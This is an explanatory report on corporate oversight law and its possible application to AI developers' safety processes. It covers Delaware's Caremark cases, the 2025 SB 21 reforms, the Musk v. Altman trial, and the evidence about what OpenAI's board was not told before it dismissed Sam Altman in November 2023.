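For years plaintiffs seldom succeeded with either argument. That began to change with a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the company's products killed three people. VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, recounts that management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and that the board's minutes for that year mentioned none of them, according to the shareholder who sued.

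The lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell did have controls and that the shareholder was really complaining that they hadn't worked. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell had argued that it followed food-safety regulations, but as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, the court held that this did not show that the *board* was monitoring food safety. The complaint supported an inference that there was no board-level system for bringing food-safety problems to the directors' attention.

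The Boeing case followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the Court of Chancery found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it ignored warning signs between the two. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) notes that those signs included press reports about the first crash. A warning therefore need not come from management. The directors later settled for $237.5 million.

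Both rulings came before any trial. The judges decided that the allegations, if true, could justify holding the directors liable, but no court later found them liable.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the company's senior managers. McDonald's shareholders had sued its former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed staff himself. The court refused to dismiss the oversight claim against him, holding that officers must gather information about their own areas and report serious warnings upward. It later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once they knew of the problem.

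The McDonald's decision is the closest Delaware law comes to requiring management to tell the board bad news. It requires officers to report serious problems upward, but not always to the board itself. A head of safety who reports a failed test to the chief executive may have done enough, and whether the board hears about it then depends on the chief executive. An officer is also liable only for acting in bad faith, so an honest misjudgment about what the board needed to hear would not breach the duty.

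### Why these claims usually fail

The judge in the Boeing case repeated an old description of an oversight claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law", according to Mondaq (2021). Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which means roughly that they knew they were neglecting their duty. Even serious carelessness isn't enough. A board that has a safety committee, receives regular reports and keeps minutes of the discussion has usually done enough to defeat the first kind of claim, even if the reports were poor.

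These suits also face a procedural obstacle because they are derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether to sue. To bypass the board, a shareholder must show in detail, before getting access to the other side's evidence, that too many directors are compromised for the board to decide fairly. Directors may be compromised if they face a substantial risk of liability or are too close to someone who does.

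The Blue Bell shareholder got past this stage partly by using section 220 to obtain company records, as barfblog's *Faith-based food safety sucks* describes. Minutes that never mention a danger are good evidence that the board wasn't monitoring it.

### Would the duty cover AI safety?

Delaware's courts do not appear to have applied the duty of oversight to the safety of an AI model. The board of a leading developer could hardly argue that safety is a side issue, given how often these companies warn of catastrophic risks. If it had no committee or regular report on safety, it would closely resemble the board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, which allegedly had neither for food safety.

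Suppose a board does have a safety committee, but management leaves one failed test out of its monthly report. The first kind of claim probably fails because a reporting system exists. The second fails because the directors never saw the warning, so they can't have consciously ignored it. The manager who left out the test might be liable if they acted in bad faith, but someone would first have to discover the omission. The oversight duty is therefore strongest against boards that ask for nothing and much weaker where a board receives regular but misleading reports.

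The law is also unsettled on how far directors must monitor the risks of AI. Courts have mostly used the duty of oversight to enforce compliance with the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery declined to apply it to Citigroup's directors for missing the risks of subprime mortgages, which the court treated as a business risk. Food and aircraft makers have long had detailed safety rules. AI developers have fewer, though a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest to publish a safety framework and follow it. A court might expect directors to monitor compliance with that framework without expecting them to ask whether it covers the right dangers.

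A derivative suit compensates the company for its own losses. Blue Bell and Boeing lost a great deal of money. If an AI model harmed people who could never make the developer pay, or nearly caused a disaster, the developer might have few losses to recover.

PBC status adds less than one might expect. A PBC can generally excuse its directors from paying damages for failing to balance profit against its other aims, unless they had a conflict of interest or its charter treats such a failure as bad faith. The Delaware Code does require a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The report must contain objective facts, which gives the board a reason to collect some. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the company need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

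### Who can go to court

A right to information is worth more if somebody can enforce it. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for doing so at a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation. They can investigate and sue, but they also settle matters by negotiation, and outsiders may learn little about how they reached the result. They reached their 2025 agreements with OpenAI this way. When OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk sued the company, the judge wouldn't let the jury hear what the attorneys general had decided. She noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that neither attorney general's office would have a witness at the trial, so the evidence would be a "one-sided presentation of an extra-judicial negotiation".

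Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he sued partly as a donor trying to enforce the charity's purpose. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, so the result is little guide to how a donor who sued in time would fare.

Only shareholders above the ownership threshold can sue over how a PBC balances profit and mission, but an ordinary derivative suit has no minimum holding, as H2O points out. Someone with a single share in Anthropic could therefore apparently sue its directors for ignoring safety warnings, provided the claim was about failed oversight and a loss to the company. A member of the public who owns no shares could not bring such a suit, and PBC directors owe no duty to the people their company affects. Someone injured by a product might sue the company for the injury, but could not sue to make its board better informed.

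### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which made it harder to challenge directors over conflicts of interest and reduced what shareholders can inspect. Directors kept their own broad right of inspection.

This law shortened the list of records that shareholders can see. A shareholder in a future case like Blue Bell could still get the minutes and show that they never mentioned listeria. The test results that stayed with management would be harder to get, and they are the evidence that there was something to report. If the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

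SB 21 also created safe harbours for deals in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has an interest. Most deals with a controlling shareholder qualify if a committee of at least two disinterested directors knows the material facts and approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Management therefore has a reason to inform the committee fully, at least about that deal. A body that can choose a majority of a company's directors counts as a controlling shareholder, so the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust would both seem to be controlling shareholders.

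For listed companies, the law now presumes that a director has no stake in a deal if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules and they are not a party to the deal. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn that presumption. Being nominated by an interested party doesn't by itself count against a director. This fairly narrow test of independence concerns ties that might distort a director's judgment of a particular transaction, so a director can pass it while knowing almost nothing about the company's technology.

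A shareholder of the energy company Clearway soon challenged the law. He had sued over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, and he argued that the safe harbours unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway* (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The ruling upheld the parts of SB 21 dealing with conflicted transactions (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). The new limits on inspection were not at issue.

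### What an expert said a nonprofit board must insist on

The legal minimum is low, and good practice may require much more. In May 2026 David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as Musk's expert witness on the customs of nonprofit boards in the case against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000.

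Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. He called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," he said, as quoted in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a required safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This standard is sensible for a board that can't judge a model's safety itself but can find out whether the review took place. But Schizer had no role in establishing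 what happened at OpenAI, and his conclusion that it had departed from nonprofit custom depended on facts that Musk's side still had to prove.

A lawyer for Microsoft, also a defendant, cross-examined Schizer and suggested that he knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to assess a board's responsibilities. The lawyer also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. Schizer had testified that the nonprofit gave up value in its deals without properly assessing what it got in return, and he answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

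OpenAI called its own experts to rebut Schizer. According to Local News Matters, Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the parent charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit did. John Coates of Harvard Law School testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions on the nonprofit's deals. Coates preferred 30% of a $200 billion company to "a much larger share of a much smaller pie", according to *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby*.

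In these press accounts, the rebuttal was about money and corporate structure. Neither expert is reported as arguing that a chief executive may keep safety information from the board. The defence disputed the facts on that subject. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

Because of the verdict on timing, the court never had to decide whether OpenAI had met Schizer's standard. But a board can apply that standard without a court. Directors who no longer trust what the chief executive tells them can dismiss him or her without proving bad faith.

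## What was OpenAI's board not told before November 2023?

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave the public no examples. Most of the known examples come from an interview that one of the four gave in 2024 and from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026.

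Altman denies deceiving the board, but he accepted under cross-examination that there had been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

### Who gave evidence

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman came from outside the company. Helen Toner was an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its leading scientists. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, held the other two seats.

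The table lists the main witnesses on what the board knew. Several of them gave depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial. The judge told jurors to treat the depositions like live testimony.

| Witness | Position before the dismissal | How they gave their account | Ties that could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Outside director from 2021 | Podcast interview in 2024, video deposition | Left the board after Altman's return |
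| Tasha McCauley | Outside director from 2018 | Video deposition | Left the board after Altman's return |
| Shivon Zilis | Director from 2020 to 2023 | Trial testimony | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Video deposition | Co-founded another AI company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and scientist | Deposition in October 2025, trial testimony | Founded another AI company, but still has a financial interest in OpenAI |
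| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Trial testimony | Defendant in the case |

Nearly all of these people had some reason to favor one side. Sutskever had reasons to favor each. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that his stake in OpenAI had gained value since he left and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to protect OpenAI, so it is more telling that he stood by having written a harsh memo about its chief executive.

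The board was evidently poorly informed about one of its own members as well as about management. According to Wang, Zilis testified that she and Musk had agreed to keep confidential that he was the father of her children. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish it. By then she had been on the board for about two years. Brockman testified that some directors wanted her to leave, and that he and Altman persuaded them to let her stay.

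### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the directors had no advance notice: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

Toner later repeated under oath that the directors hadn't known about the launch of ChatGPT. In her deposition she added that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis supported her at the trial, saying the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports.

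Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board after the dismissal and answered for OpenAI in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They did not dispute that the board had received no notice. There is good evidence for their point that the launch had seemed minor. One employee told The Atlantic that staff had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

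This is a reasonable defense of Altman's honesty, because a public release does not conceal a product, and he may have thought the release too minor to mention. But if OpenAI's own staff could not tell that ChatGPT would matter, a board that hears only what the chief executive considers important will miss some of the biggest events even when the executive is completely honest. A fixed rule, such as notifying directors before any public release, would not have depended on anyone predicting the product's importance.

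### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner said in the same interview that Altman had not told the board he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he often described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The fund invests in young companies that use AI and had $175 million from Microsoft and other outside partners. Other directors were also surprised to learn that Altman owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

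OpenAI has acknowledged that the fund was in Altman's name. In February 2024 it said that it had wanted to start quickly, that its unusual structure made this the easiest way to do so, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. It also said that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

Both sides could be right about the money, because a legal owner isn't always entitled to the profits. A trustee, for example, legally owns property for somebody else's benefit. But directors could have confirmed that the fund worked this way only if they had known about it and asked to see its terms.

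OpenAI's rules barred anyone with a stake in the for-profit arm from voting on conflicts between investors and the mission. Altman's ownership of the fund apparently did not break this rule, because the fund was separate from the for-profit arm. But if he stood to gain from the fund, which OpenAI denies, it could have given him a reason to want OpenAI's technology to spread quickly. The other directors would probably have wanted to know about his ownership when deciding how much weight to give his advice.

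### What Altman said about safety reviews

Toner's most serious claim, given the board's safety mission, is that Altman repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this left the board with almost no way to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to an outside review, which had found that the dismissal was not due to concerns about product safety (Fortune, 2024). That finding does not answer her claim, because directors can object to receiving wrong information about safety tests without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

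The main safety process in dispute was the deployment safety board's review of new models before release. Some accounts mention a joint safety committee with Microsoft, which was apparently the same body. Those accounts also tend to conflate several incidents involving versions of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid version from 2023.

The earliest case dates from the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is accurate, Altman gave the directors false information about a checkable fact, though he may have made an honest mistake.

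Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and according to the same summary, Altman did not tell the board. How serious this alleged omission was depends partly on when Altman himself learned of the test, which is unclear from the summary. Outside directors would have had particular trouble learning about the test by themselves because a partner company ran it.

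The incident that drew the most attention at the trial concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

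This last allegation is about what Altman told one of his executives. The directors heard it only because Sutskever put it in his memo, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Musk's lawyer went further when he asked the expert witness David Schizer to assume that GPT-4 Turbo had received no safety review at all. Murati's reported testimony doesn't establish that, and Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee.

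The defense used Sutskever's deposition to show how little he had checked. He had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review of GPT-4 Turbo, he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." This weakens the memo more than it weakens Murati's account, because she was describing a conversation she had taken part in.

Altman's reported answers at the trial were more general. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. OpenAI also called Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its current board, to testify, and he said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. But Kolter became a director in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about what Altman told the earlier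 board.

Toner's testimony partly explained why it mattered so much to her whether reviews had taken place. She said that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no settled way to test whether they are safe, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner said the safety committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors came to doubt even what Altman told them about the committee's approvals.

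### What directors heard about Helen Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. She says that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to try to force her off the board. The complaint, as widely reported, was that he misrepresented to some directors what others thought of her. Toner says the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, and that his conduct further damaged their trust.

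Toner made this claim in an interview, not under oath. Sutskever's sworn deposition supports part of the background. He said he found her article strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He and Altman had discussed asking her to leave, and at one point he supported it. Altman could therefore truthfully have told the others that a colleague wanted her to go. In the published part of his deposition, Sutskever did not say that Altman had misquoted anyone on the subject.

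OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner had ties to Anthropic. She had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker once connected with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, works at Anthropic, where her brother Dario is chief executive. Sutskever said he knew only vaguely of Toner's connection. Even if the connection influenced what she wrote, it would not show whether Altman told the truth about her colleagues' views.

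Toner's seat mattered because the vote passed with four directors, the smallest possible majority on a board of six. If an ally of Altman's had replaced her, the remaining three could not have outvoted him. The narrow majority also meant that the independent directors had to be able to trust what they heard about one another. When directors mostly speak to the chief executive and seldom to each other, he is their main source on their colleagues' opinions as well as on the company.

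### How the concerns reached the outside directors

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before it happened. As a director, he was entitled to raise his concerns at a board meeting. He testified that he waited because he thought removal wasn't feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in quick succession in 2023, which changed the board's balance.

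He then approached Toner privately. They had not spoken often that year, and he knew McCauley no better. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner called this conversation a starting point for the decision to fire Altman, though she said there was no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

After Sutskever talked with the three outside directors, one or all of them asked him for supporting evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

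Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared a leak, and he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He testified that he wanted the directors to know about the problem and that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had reason to be cautious, since one section of the memo alleged "subtle retaliation" by Altman after she had given him critical feedback. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the dismissal.

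Much of the memo was second-hand. For instance, it stated that the startup investor Y Combinator, which Altman had once led, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When asked why he hadn't spoken to others named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him because he had fully believed Murati.

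The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including the OpenAI employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz examined the memos for The New Yorker and found no single decisive incident in them. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described an accumulation of small, detailed patterns. This fits Toner's complaint that Altman had a harmless explanation for each incident.

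The more incidents there are, the less likely it is that all of them have harmless explanations. Suppose a director thinks each of five incidents has a 70% chance of being innocent. If the incidents are independent, the chance that all five are innocent is about 17% (0.7⁵). But these incidents were not fully independent evidence, since Murati was the source for a large part of the memo. If she had misunderstood Altman's way of working, that could have affected many of the examples. The obvious way to check was to talk to more people.

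### Why a private route was a poor substitute

Two executives took a personal risk to give the outside directors much of their evidence. One had waited a year to do so, and apparently neither had been instructed to keep the board informed. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports.

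Secrecy also made it difficult for the directors to check what they were told. They could have called Kwon to test the GPT-4 Turbo claim, but Altman might well have learned within hours that the board was asking about his honesty. A proper investigation risked exposing their sources and giving Altman time to organize opposition, but without one they had to act on incomplete evidence. The outside review later criticized them for dismissing him without a full inquiry, though it is hard to see how they could have held one in secret.

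A routine channel for information would have made this choice easier. If directors had regularly met the general counsel without Altman, one more meeting would not have seemed significant. If the safety committee had sent its decisions straight to the board, Toner could have checked how many GPT-4 enhancements it had approved, without relying on Altman or on a colleague willing to contradict him. The directors might also have learned, just as usefully, that some of their suspicions were wrong.

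An insider on the board did not solve the problem either. Sutskever worked at the company every day and had the same legal rights as any other director, but he kept quiet while he thought Altman had enough support on the board. Danish foundation-owned companies seemed to benefit from sharing one or two directors with their foundations, but this helps only if those directors are willing to speak up. Sutskever also attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience. More experienced directors might have insisted on seeing the committee's records long before the relationship broke down.

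### What the WilmerHale review found

Altman returned as chief executive within days. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor and Summers had interviewed several leading firms first. WilmerHale's lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

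Its conclusions gave each side something. WilmerHale found that:

- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
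- The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.
- The board was within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board unanimously declared Altman and Brockman the right leaders for OpenAI. Its members still included D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. The company also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report problems, and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

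OpenAI released no full report, interview notes or supporting documents. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The summary also did not discuss the Startup Fund or the GPT-4 incidents, and it contained no finding on whether Altman had misled anybody. A finding that the board accurately described its reasons shows only that the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid, not that they were correct.

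The finding about safety has caused the most confusion. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman, and that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". Toner's complaint was that directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety processes. She had not claimed that a dangerous product prompted the dismissal, and she had rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. WilmerHale's published conclusions neither confirm nor contradict her complaint.

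WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is also narrow, because boards often dismiss chief executives they are not obliged to dismiss. The public cannot judge how well the firm weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers said that Toner and McCauley had both given ample input. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he had been too removed from the process to assess the investigation.

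### What the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had used money given for a charitable purpose to build a business that made insiders rich. The former directors' evidence supported his argument that the nonprofit had lost control of the business, and his lawyers could also use it to attack Altman's credibility.

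Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", but the case came to depend on whether Musk had sued in time. He had two to three years to sue, depending on the claim, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the plans for a for-profit arm and waited too long. Musk testified that he had waited because, until 2023, he did not think OpenAI had betrayed the charity.

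On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. An appeal would first have to address the timing, so even a successful one might not resolve what Altman told the board.

The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors. Even a verdict for Musk might have left most of these questions open, because he could have won on the use of charitable assets without the court ruling on any particular statement to the board.

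The trial put people's accounts on record under oath, where lawyers could test them, but it also produced claims that went beyond the evidence. KTVU reports that Musk's lawyer told Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman replied that he wasn't aware of it "in those words". But Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonest behavior. The judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts.

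### What is agreed and what is still disputed

The individual allegations rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Subject | What is agreed or conceded | What is disputed or unclear | Main evidence for the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | OpenAI's 2024 reply did not contest that the board had no notice | Whether the launch seemed important enough to report | Sworn testimony from Toner and Zilis |
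| Startup Fund | Altman was its legal owner | What he told directors, and whether he had any financial interest | Toner's interview, and OpenAI's statements about the ownership |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Little on the public record | What Altman told the board, and whether he knew it was wrong | Toner's account |
| Microsoft's test in India | Little on the public record | When Altman knew about the test | Press reporting |
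| GPT-4 Turbo | Little on the public record | Whether Altman misreported the lawyers' view, and whether a review took place | Murati's sworn testimony, and screenshots she supplied |
| Toner's seat | Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed her leaving | Whether Altman lied to directors about it | Toner's interview |

Altman, his former directors and WilmerHale all agree that trust had broken down. The wider claim that Altman was often dishonest is disputed. Toner, McCauley and Murati gave sworn testimony to similar effect, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had made the claim in his memo. Wang reports that Altman, also under oath, blamed "misunderstandings" and criticized the way the board had removed him. Having four witnesses strengthens the claim, but they should not count as four independent sources because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati.

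The claims about the GPT-4 enhancements and Toner's seat depend mainly on Toner's account, and the GPT-4 Turbo claim mainly on Murati's, though she spoke under oath about a conversation she took part in. Kwon could say what advice he gave. The safety committee's records, if it kept any, should show which GPT-4 enhancements it approved and whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

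## Why was OpenAI's board unable to make the dismissal last?

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023 had the legal right to do so, and no investor could overrule them. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. By November 22, Altman was set to return and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

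### Five days in November 2023

Greg Brockman chaired OpenAI's six-member board. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that on Thursday, November 16, directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever signed a document ending Altman's employment. The document made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and they told her that night. Many details of the next few days come from exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of them, cautioned that they were a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

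On Friday, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman the news at noon, California time. OpenAI (2023) immediately published an announcement in which the board accused Altman of a lack of candor that had hindered its work and predicted "a seamless transition". The board had also removed Brockman as a director but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers.

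By Saturday evening, Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and any colleagues who followed him. That weekend, OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more open to this than he was. He said Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Toner publicly denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger anyway, because its 2019 investment had given it an effective veto.

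The directors were negotiating with Altman too. He complained to Murati by text that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", but he and Nadella rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. On Sunday the board publicly stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

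On Monday, employees sent the board an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed, and wrote online that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

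On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a board of three: D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman got his job back without his board seat, and he accepted an investigation into his dismissal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned him that this was "too risky" because his future would depend on Summers. OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, by then November 22 on the East Coast.

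### Few people heard the board's reasons

After the vote, the directors knew more about the dispute than almost anyone whose support they needed, but they shared very little of what they knew. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from directors about the specifics of their decision, and he called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reports. Even Shear, whom the board had just hired, made investigating how the dismissal came about one of his main aims, according to PYMNTS.

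The board's Sunday statement went slightly further than its first, saying that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company, but it again gave no examples. Most employees therefore had to rely on what they knew of Altman and what his supporters told them. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", though this account is second-hand.

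A fuller explanation might still not have been enough, because someone can agree with many of the complaints about a chief executive and still think that dismissing him would do more harm. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and early on Monday she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", but she still signed the letter. According to Lopatto, she later testified that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

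The directors' reasons for staying silent after dismissing Altman are not obvious. In December, Toner was still declining to discuss specific incidents. Protecting Murati was probably one difficulty. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision. Publishing the evidence might have exposed Murati as its source while the board was relying on her, as interim chief executive, to keep the company together.

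### Employees had a lot of money at stake

Many employees owned shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm. According to press reports at the time, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy some of these shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. If most of the researchers left, the shares might soon be worth very little.

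*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that while Microsoft was considering hiring the whole team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Split evenly among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each. The real distribution was surely much less even, but many ordinary employees must have had a lot to lose.

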